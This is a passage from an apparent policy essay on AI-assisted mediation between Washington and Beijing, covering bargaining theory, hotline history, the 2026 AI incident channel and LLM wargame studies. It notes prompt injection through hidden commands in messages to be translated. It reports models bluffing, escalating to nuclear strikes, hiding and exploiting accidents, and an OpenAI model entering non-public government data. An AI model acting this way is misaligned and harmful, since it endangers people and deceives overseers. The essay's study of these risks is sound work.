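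But A needs a reason to think the report is honest, and Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral peacemaker cannot give it one. Only the larger demand can lead to war, so a mediator that cares only about peace will recommend the cautious one by reporting that B is resolute, whatever it has found. A can work this out, so it ignores the report. A will believe a mediator that also wants A to do well, because such a mediator would say so if it thought B would back down. But a mediator that cares more about A's gains than A does also lacks credibility, because it would urge boldness even against a resolute opponent.

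Kydd's two main cases fit this argument. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The message was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri answered, "The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that a NATO ground attack was a serious possibility. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the threatened invasion was unimportant.

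Later research is less favourable to biased mediators. Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) found that balanced mediation made agreement more likely in attempts between 1989 and 2005. Kydd analyses only one thing that mediators do, so this finding does not refute him, but it does suggest that choosing a partisan mediator has disadvantages in other parts of mediation. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, proposes other sources of credibility. A democratic government, for example, faces a political penalty if its press catches it deceiving the parties. An AI has no voters, so any such penalty would have to fall on the people who built or ran it.

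Kydd's argument poses a problem for an AI mediator between Washington and Beijing. By his logic, American leaders would believe what a system told them about Chinese resolve if it shared their aims, but such a system would be closer to an AI adviser than to a mediator. Kydd concedes that the mediator in his own model somewhat resembles an adviser. Unlike almost any human envoy, an AI could have no preference about the outcome, not even for peace, and so no motive to lie. Its designers would have to reward it for accuracy alone, despite the natural wish to build a mediator that favors peace, and then convince both governments that it had no preference.

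### A mediator that withholds part of what it learns

In *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), each side's secret is its military strength rather than its cost of fighting. The mediator has no information of its own and no power to enforce anything. It can only collect confidential reports from the two sides and decide what to propose.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, turned the theory into a game with simple numbers. Two players contest 100 points, and a war destroys 30 of them. Each player is strong or weak with equal probability. Evenly matched players get 35 each from a war, while a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one. An equal split is not enough to keep the peace, because a strong player who knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from fighting. The players report their strength privately, and the mediator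 follows this rule:

- If both report weakness, it proposes 50–50.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, it proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong player five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise.
- If both report strength, it proposes 50–50 half the time. Otherwise it quits, and they fight.

If the players report honestly and accept every proposal, they keep the peace seven times in eight.

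The threat to quit deters weak players from claiming to be strong. A weak player that lies may win a bigger share from another weak player, but against a strong one it risks a war that leaves it with nothing. With these numbers, it gets 43.75 on average whether it lies or tells the truth.

The mediator gets strong players to accept an even split by not telling them how strong their opponent is. A strong player offered 50–50 would get 70 by fighting a weak opponent and 35 by fighting a strong one, but it cannot tell which it faces. The chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so war is also worth 50 on average and the player has no reason to refuse. If the mediator always revealed the opponent's strength, it would have to offer 70–30 to every mismatched pair. Weak players would then be more tempted to claim strength, and to deter them the mediator would have to quit on four out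 of five strong pairs instead of half. The chance of peace would fall from 87.5 to 80 percent.

Hörner and colleagues prove that, within their model, such a mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator with the power to impose terms. The result requires the mediator to walk away from two strong parties when an equal split would satisfy both. Kydd doubts that any real mediator who wanted peace would do this, and objects that the mediator in theories of this kind is "really an automaton". An AI could be such an automaton, following a rule that its operators fix and publish in advance.

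The experiment at Columbia University included a mediator of this type. Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions of 12 people, mostly undergraduates, and projected the computer's rule on a screen whenever it mediated. With the numbers above, weak players admitted their weakness 57 percent of the time to the computer, 38 percent to another participant acting as mediator, and 31 percent when they wrote directly to their opponents. Yet players with a computer mediator reached peace no more often than those who wrote to each other directly.

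One reason is that the optimal rule leaves no margin for error. A strong player offered 50–50 is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak players falsely claim strength, that player is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. Each departure from the ideal strategy usually reduced a player's payoff only slightly, so players had little reason to correct it, but together these departures caused many more wars. The game also has several equilibria, and most are less peaceful than the one in the theory.

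Students playing for an average of $28 are a poor substitute for national leaders, who would have advisers and far more at stake. But leaders would also have more to fear from admitting weakness, so they probably wouldn't be more candid. They would also have to accept, before a crisis, a mediator designed to withdraw in some of the most dangerous cases.

Hörner and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the theory, which is that confidential mediation helps only when the secret is a government's strength. In the worked example the secret is B's cost of war, which doesn't affect what A would get from fighting, so keeping A uncertain gains nothing. A mediator without information of its own could guarantee peace in this example only by limiting A to 0.55 or less. A expects 0.68 from its ultimatum, so it would have no reason to agree to the mediation.

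### Deals that one side would later break

Two governments can know everything about each other and still fight, because neither can bind itself to keep a deal. Fearon's simplest case is an advantage in striking first. If A is more likely to win by attacking than by waiting for B to attack, each side needs more from a peaceful settlement to refrain from attacking. No deal is stable once the difference between A's two chances of winning exceeds the combined costs of war. In the worked example with a resolute B, those costs add up to 0.15. If A would win with probability 0.58 by attacking and 0.42 by waiting, the difference is 0.16, so every settlement gives at least one side a reason to attack. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides prefer to war.

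He considers preventive war more important. Suppose A is growing stronger, so that its chance of winning will rise from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in the next period and stay there. The two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period. B values each future period at a fraction δ of the one before, and war costs B *c*<sub>B</sub> once. B will attack now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)².

The condition compares B's coming loss of power with its cost of fighting. A could offer B the entire prize today, but A will demand more once it is stronger and cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01 × *c*<sub>B</sub>. B attacks unless war would cost it at least 4, which is the value of everything in dispute for four years.

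In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, although Fearon doubts that it alone caused the war. A race to build superintelligence could produce the same fear, since the country falling behind would expect to bargain from a much weaker position later. In one ending of *AI 2027*, China begins to consider war for roughly this reason.

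Better communication cannot solve this problem, because both sides already understand the situation. A mediator that knew the exact figures in the formula would only confirm to B that it should attack. It might still help by proposing limits on A's growth. If a deal kept A's later chance of winning to 0.55, the left side of the condition would be slightly negative, and B would gain nothing from a preventive war, however little the war harmed it. Fearon points out that a rising state may itself want to give up some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. The limit works best if it is hard to reverse. Scrapping missiles, for example, works better than promising not to use them, because only scrapping them changes the balance of power that created the problem. A mediator can suggest such terms, but B will not rely on them unless someone can check and enforce them.

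Territory can also create a commitment problem if it makes whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, largely because its leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The customs inspections in the invented Taiwan crisis raise a similar problem. Accepting them would give Beijing control over the island's trade and a stronger position for its next demand, even though it might look less damaging than fighting.

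Fearon's third explanation is a stake that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. He notes that governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. When they refuse, the reason is usually domestic politics. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. For example, both sides might prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, but the loser of the lottery could fight anyway.

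### U Thant and the secret missile trade

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of mediation between nuclear powers. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba and would stop ships from bringing more, a blockade he called a "quarantine". Two days later U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to suspend the shipments and Kennedy to suspend the quarantine. According to *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), many of Kennedy's advisers scorned the appeal, but Kennedy asked Thant to send another.

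Kennedy could have made the same request himself. Because it came from Thant, Khrushchev could hold back ships out of respect for the United Nations instead of fear of the US Navy, and Kennedy could seek a pause without appearing to ask for one. Neither Fearon's model nor Kydd's covers this benefit of a mediator, because in both a proposal means the same thing whoever makes it.

How much difference Thant made is uncertain. *Unsung Mediator* reports that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told a Senate committee in 1963 that Thant's intervention had led to the diversion of the Soviet ships. But Stevenson had reason to praise the institution where he worked, and Khrushchev appears to have ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back before Thant's first appeal reached him. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with Armageddon*, nevertheless considers Thant's role critical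 and thinks the crisis might have ended in violence if the United Nations had not existed. *Unsung Mediator* also credits Thant with pressing, in public and in private, for an American promise not to invade Cuba, which became part of the settlement.

Another part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis stayed secret. On 27 October 1962, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept quiet about the promise. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, and the Jupiters were gone by the following April. Bringing Turkey into the bargain gave Khrushchev something that President Kennedy could concede in secret, whereas an open trade would have alarmed NATO allies and angered American voters.

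Thant did not carry that promise. The two governments sent the most sensitive concession through their own private channel and used Thant for proposals that worked better in public. The case is therefore good evidence that confidentiality is valuable, but only weak evidence that governments will confide in a mediator.

An AI might find it hard to do what Thant did. *Unsung Mediator* traces his first appeal to a request from the smaller, newer and neutral members of the United Nations, so he spoke for governments whose opinion mattered to both superpowers. A suggestion from software would give a leader much less political cover for backing down.

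### What an AI could change and what it could not

The most promising use of an AI mediator is verifying private facts, such as the cause of the network failure on day 5 of the invented crisis. The mediator might also combine both militaries' secret data into one estimate of how a war would go. Fearon reasons that fully rational governments would agree about their chances if they pooled what they knew. But a government could alter its records before handing them over, so the AI would need to check them against other evidence, such as satellite images. Even the estimate alone could reveal a secret. If a mediator had told the Russians in 1904 that Japan had an even chance of winning, they would have started looking for the reason.

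Resolve is harder to verify than equipment. An AI could count ships or trace supplies, but these are only clues to what a few leaders are willing to suffer, and the leaders may not have decided. An AI that can detect bluffs might still mistake a real threat for one. Leaders may also ignore a good military estimate. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because an opponent stood firm in a crisis.

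An AI mediator might also keep confidences better than a human. Its operators could erase its memory after a negotiation, which no one can do to a human envoy, and could commit it in advance to a rule about what it reveals. Both governments would still need proof that nobody had copied its memory. The Columbia experiment suggests that even with that proof, they might be more candid but no less likely to fight.

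AI tools that draft compromises and staged withdrawals could also compare thousands of packages and ask each side privately which it would accept. They could perhaps find a concession like the withdrawal of the Jupiter missiles sooner than tired officials would. Each side would still have a reason to understate what it would accept. And a package that both prefer today does not remove the commitment problem if one of them will be able to abandon it next year.

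None of this helps if a leader wants the war. Suppose A's leader expects a political gain from fighting that outweighs the losses, so that A's cost of war in the worked example changes from 0.1 to −0.1. War is now worth 0.6 to A, but a resolute B will concede no more than 0.55, so no settlement is acceptable to both. A mediator also can't find a settlement if neither side will divide the stake, whatever it is offered in return. An AI might help Washington and Beijing bargain well over inspections, patrols, arms sales and timing, but no combination of those would settle whether Taiwan belongs to China.

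## Opening a channel and getting both governments to accept a mediator

Any mediator between Washington and Beijing, human or AI, needs a communication line that both governments will answer and their permission to use it. The two governments already have several lines, but Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered during some of the tensest moments of the past 25 years. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to open another line, for warnings about AI incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed having an AI carry those warnings.

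### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged US plane landed on Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, yet he and his colleagues telephoned for hours without reaching anyone who would talk. The two countries' leaders had had a direct line since 1998, so the calls did not fail for lack of equipment.

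The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, but Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry later said the American use of force had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation.

By then China had suspended much of the regular contact between the two militaries. It had cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The agreement did not end the disruption permanently, since *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American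 Security (CNAS) in Washington, refers to military talks as "newly revived" in May 2026.

Calls between the two militaries have worked at least once. During the scare of October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. But nobody had died, and reassurance is easier to receive than a complaint. A quarantine of Taiwan would look more like 2022, when China cut contact because of a dispute over the island. An AI mediator that depended on the ordinary military lines could lose its connection in the kind of crisis it was built for.

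### Why Beijing leaves the phone ringing

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, like Swaine, thinks Chinese officials stay silent because they are waiting for their leaders to agree on a response. She argues that this may take days or longer, and that junior officers have no authority to improvise in the meantime (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

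Her explanation fits 2001 well. It fits the balloon incident less well, because China's defence ministry gave a political reason for its refusal, though the silence may have begun in confusion and officials may have found the reason afterwards. China clearly cut military contact deliberately in 2022. It withdraws access to its officers when Washington offends it, and American officials want that access enough to notice when they lose it.

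Chinese officials and scholars have also long objected to the purpose of crisis lines. They argue that American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that a reliable hotline would make Washington bolder by reassuring it that it could contain any accident. They therefore see a better line as a concession to the United States, and think China should get something in return.

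The remedy depends on why Chinese officials are silent. If they have no position yet, they might accept a system that confirms receipt and gives them time to decide. If they are using silence as a punishment, or to keep American patrols cautious, better technology won't end it.

### What the two governments have agreed

The oldest relevant commitment is from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CNAS describes it as the result of a year of grinding diplomacy. The statement did not provide for inspections or define human control, and what that term means in practice concerns nuclear operations more than hotlines.

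After that, little happened for almost two years. According to CNAS, China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the incident channel, a system for reporting AI incidents that "could threaten national security" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out export controls on chips, a bitter dispute that could easily have sunk it. China accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit.

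The two governments announced the result separately. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American version from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
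|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions are so close that officials presumably negotiated them together. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. An American official who took "SI incidents" literally might report only failures of the most advanced models, while a Chinese official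 would expect to hear about a simple program that had steered a drone off course.

Beijing's account of the presidents' conversation, which Lonergan also quotes, includes the principle that "AI must be kept under human control." Bessent later spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Those positions are compatible with an AI that translates and delivers messages, but would be hard to reconcile with an AI guarantor that decides when a side has broken a deal.

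The Chinese text mentions military communications almost as an afterthought, below its eight numbered points and in the same sentence as the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. In that sentence, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. No public report up to early December 2026 shows that the memorandum has been signed.

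The AI line and the military line are separate projects, and economic officials have led the first. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade talks were among the few regular contacts still working, so it was sensible to start there. But the Treasury does not control American cyber operations or naval forces. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, is formally responsible for AI, while AsiaOne notes that responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies.

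### The November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

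A week after the speech, the channel was still largely undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

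Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle it. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese account records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

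It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange. Neither government had announced a date for it by 17 November, and no public report up to early December describes a separate meeting. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. No thresholds, staffing or procedures from it have been made public. The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again.

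### Confidence-building and its limits

Lonergan argues that critics and supporters should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They might reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation, even though they don't limit either country's AI, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement. Arms control would limit what each side can build and would normally need some way to check compliance.

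This is a fair description, and it means that hawks in either capital have less to fear from the channel than from a treaty, since their side gives up no capability by joining. For the same reason, joining reveals little about a government's intentions.

CNAS also addresses the related objection that agreements of this kind bind the United States more than China. It concedes that China has complied poorly with past commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argues that talks can also convey firm warnings and help each side tell whether an AI weapon was used by accident or on purpose. Its examples are an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target and an autonomous drone ship that collides with another country's.

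Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals in September 2026, shortly before the summit. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne summarises the proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the target might be unable to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also asks for a common definition of "meaningful human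 control", because otherwise the two governments could use the term for very different degrees of machine autonomy.

Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category is useful because it is often the only honest answer in the first hours. A government that could only admit or deny responsibility would usually deny it or keep quiet. Neither government has publicly endorsed Jiang's proposals.

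A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union went further than any of the public US–China texts. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if such events could create a risk of nuclear war. That gave both sides a threshold for notification, although a vague one. The agreement covered a government that had suffered something unexplained as well as one that had caused it.

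### CATALINK

A hotline is useless if the crisis destroys it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is developing CATALINK to guard against this, and presents it as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or its escalation. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for IST, examines the planned AI incident line.

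The design combines a simple, secure terminal for leaders or their chosen officials with a network that can send a message by several routes, including radio and satellite. If an attack or a fault closes one route, the network uses another. The system carries short texts, which need far less capacity than voice or video and are easier to send through a damaged network. IST favours open designs that governments can examine, so that no country has to trust sealed equipment from a rival. It intends several nuclear-armed states to use the system alongside the lines they already have.

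CATALINK would solve the problem of failed communications, but in 2001 and 2023 the telephones worked and Chinese officials chose not to talk. It would matter more in a war that had begun with cyberattacks or strikes on satellites. Sharing the line with other countries might make China slightly less willing to close it to punish Washington, because China would also lose contact with everyone else on it, though it could still stay connected and not reply.

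### What an AI on the line would need

The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 is a helpful model for an AI messenger. It carried text because leaders can misunderstand speech and answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so both governments knew the line worked before they needed it.

The first addition would be a way to authenticate messages. Each authorised office would sign its messages with a secret digital key. The receiving side could use a matching public key to check which office had signed a message and whether anyone had altered it since. A signature doesn't prove that the message is true or that the key hasn't been stolen, so the rules might require two officials to sign anything grave. The AI should not hold any of these keys, because a malfunction or a hacker could then issue an ultimatum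 in a president's name.

LLMs can also mistake text they are meant to process for instructions. An intruder could exploit this by hiding commands in a message to be translated, much like the fax in *Artificial Escalation*. The safest arrangement would limit the AI to producing a translation and a few warnings, and would always deliver the signed original with them.

Diplomacy makes translation harder for current models, even though it seems the easiest task for them. The 2001 crisis ended with an American letter that used the words "very sorry" twice, for the pilot's death and for the plane's unauthorised landing. Chinese state media translated them with a phrase closer to a formal apology, so each government could give its own public an acceptable account. An AI that announced every ambiguity to both sides could have ruined the compromise. An AI mediator would do better to tell the drafter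 privately how a phrase will read in the other language and let officials decide whether the vagueness is useful.

If the governments followed the 1963 practice, each could translate with its own AI and would not have to approve a shared one. A shared model would show both sides the same translation, but Beijing might not trust an American model, or Washington a Chinese one.

Both governments would need a record that neither could change without the other noticing. One established method gives each entry a short code, computed from its own text and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so the two sides can detect tampering by comparing only the latest one. If the AI acted only as a messenger, the log could contain every original, translation and warning in full. If it were a mediator that received confidential reports, a full log would show each side the other's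 secrets, so it could record only the codes of the confidential entries. If both governments later agreed to open an entry, they could use its code to check that it was the one originally sent.

An AI messenger should send only what an authorised official has signed, and it should have no other connection through which to contact an AI on the opposite side. These limits are meant to rule out secret bargains like those in *AI 2027*. Governments could agree in advance to one exception, an automatic receipt confirming that a message had arrived and naming the office that had it. The receipt would not commit Chinese leaders to a position, and American officials would not have to interpret silence. Beijing might still refuse, because once receipts were normal, a missing one would look like a threat.

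Finally, each government must have a switch that stops the AI without the other's consent. The switch should leave the line open, so that signed originals still pass to human translators, and immediately send the other side a notice that a government has stopped the AI. In a crisis that notice could cause alarm, and a hacker might trigger the switch for that purpose. Regular drills in which each side stops and restarts the system would make a stoppage look more routine.

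Both governments would have to consent to all this before a crisis, and they disagree about who should host anything they share. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry stressed the United Nations' central role in governing AI and also offered to continue the bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump opposes global rules, so a UN-run mediator is unlikely to appeal to Washington. Separate translation tools on a line between the two governments would require the least from either, and the two sides could test them on routine messages long before using them for an urgent one.

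### Day 5 on the channel as it stands

Suppose the Chinese military network in the hypothetical crisis fails at 9 a.m. in Beijing, which in summer is 9 p.m. the previous day in Washington. The collision two days earlier killed no one, but China has still not answered American calls about it.

The channel is a poor fit for this event. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bessent described it as a way for either government to alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. Here China can see the damage, but any evidence of a stray American agent is probably on American computers, and Washington can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Beijing could ask, but no published rule allows for questions or requires either government to answer them.

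Even if the agent were American, American officials might not know for some time, and they could not pass on a company's warning until they received it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026).

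The channel would be most useful if investigators in Washington found a stray agent within hours. The United States could identify the agent and explain how to block it, and Chinese engineers could test the explanation against their own network. The admission would also be more believable than a denial, because it would embarrass the United States. But it would reveal that American software could reach a Chinese military network, and the officials who guarded that secret would argue for saying nothing.

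If the investigators found no agent, Washington could say only that it had not ordered an attack and was still looking. Chinese leaders would expect a guilty government to say the same. If an ordinary fault in Chinese equipment was the cause, Washington would have no AI incident to report, and Beijing would have to interpret the silence on the channel.

If the alert then arrived at a trade or finance ministry, officials there would have to pass it to the military and on to Xi's circle, where advisers were still arguing about the collision. Nothing published sets a deadline for these handoffs. Both governments could raise their alert levels on day 6 before anyone in Beijing had approved a reply.

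With a threshold like the one of 1971, covering unexplained failures in sensitive military communications, officials would at least know to use the channel on the first morning. With automatic receipts and Jiang's "still under investigation", they would have something to send. But Xi would not learn from any of this what had broken his network. Finding out would require comparing records from both countries, and the two governments have published no way to exchange them.

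## Testing whether an AI model restrains or escalates

Washington and Beijing would want evidence of how an AI mediator behaves under pressure before opening their records to it. Since 2024, researchers have tested LLMs in simulated crises and counted how often they choose force. Almost all of these experiments cast the model as a national leader or an AI adviser. The results depend heavily on how the experiment is designed, so the same model can look cautious in one and reckless in another.

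### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had each of five LLMs play eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. Each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and the only one not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. An LLM referee also decided the results of each day's moves, so it could have made the simulated world more dangerous whatever the players did. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways such games go wrong.

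*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for an AI-enabled weapon in an American carrier group facing a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and chose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six facing the same choices.

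GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled them less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers agreed with one another so much that the researchers call it farcical. A mediator that could not distinguish pacifists from sociopaths would be a poor judge of resolve, though these models are now several generations old.

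### Payne's nuclear crises

In Payne's tournament of February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. The program revealed both choices at once. The player who chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

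Because announcements and actions were separate, Payne could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 percent of the time, Claude 72 percent and Gemini 50 percent. When Claude chose a low rung, its action matched its announcement 84 percent of the time, but in the middle of the ladder, which includes nuclear threats and the first nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see these mismatches in a running record of recent turns but failed to adapt. The tournament provides no evidence on whether a model that bluffs as a leader would also bluff as a mediator.

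GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. In nine open-ended games, the only stated limit was 40 turns, while in the other 12 the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, holding back while they took territory, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne scores the rungs of the escalation ladder from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest rung in a game was typically 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it chose a tactical nuclear strike, and its stated reasoning was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games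 and losing four of six with a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories around them, some of which were more frightening. In one, the players learned that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of that scenario in which he did not enforce the deadline. This supports his explanation, though he does not say how many such rounds there were. If he is right, a Chinese or American ultimatum could change the advice of an AI adviser that had looked safe in testing.

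The ladder had eight rungs for backing down, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating choice was "Return to Start Line", which the models took 45 times (6.9 percent). Payne finds this alarming and can't say whether training or strategic reasoning explains it. His setup explains some of it, because a player that conceded would usually lose territory to one that did not, and his scenarios included warnings of dire consequences for weakness. The result is also less bleak than it sounds, because "Return to Start Line" meant sending all forces back to their positions before the crisis. If both sides did that in the Taiwan crisis, they would have most of a settlement.

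The simulated accidents, which were revealed only to the affected player, come closest to a mediator's work. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs, and this happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted players to consider disclosing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some tried to use the accidents to their advantage instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Opposing models treated the accidents as evidence of the rival leader's character.

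Opponents might not have believed an admission anyway. A mediator with access to the program's records could have confirmed it, but the game had no such role.

### What happened in 95 percent of the games

Some reports of Payne's study say that models made nuclear threats in 95 percent of games, while others say that they used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 percent. Both statements appear in the paper and in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In 20 of the 21 games, each side at least signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, and in 20, at least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne labels tactical use.

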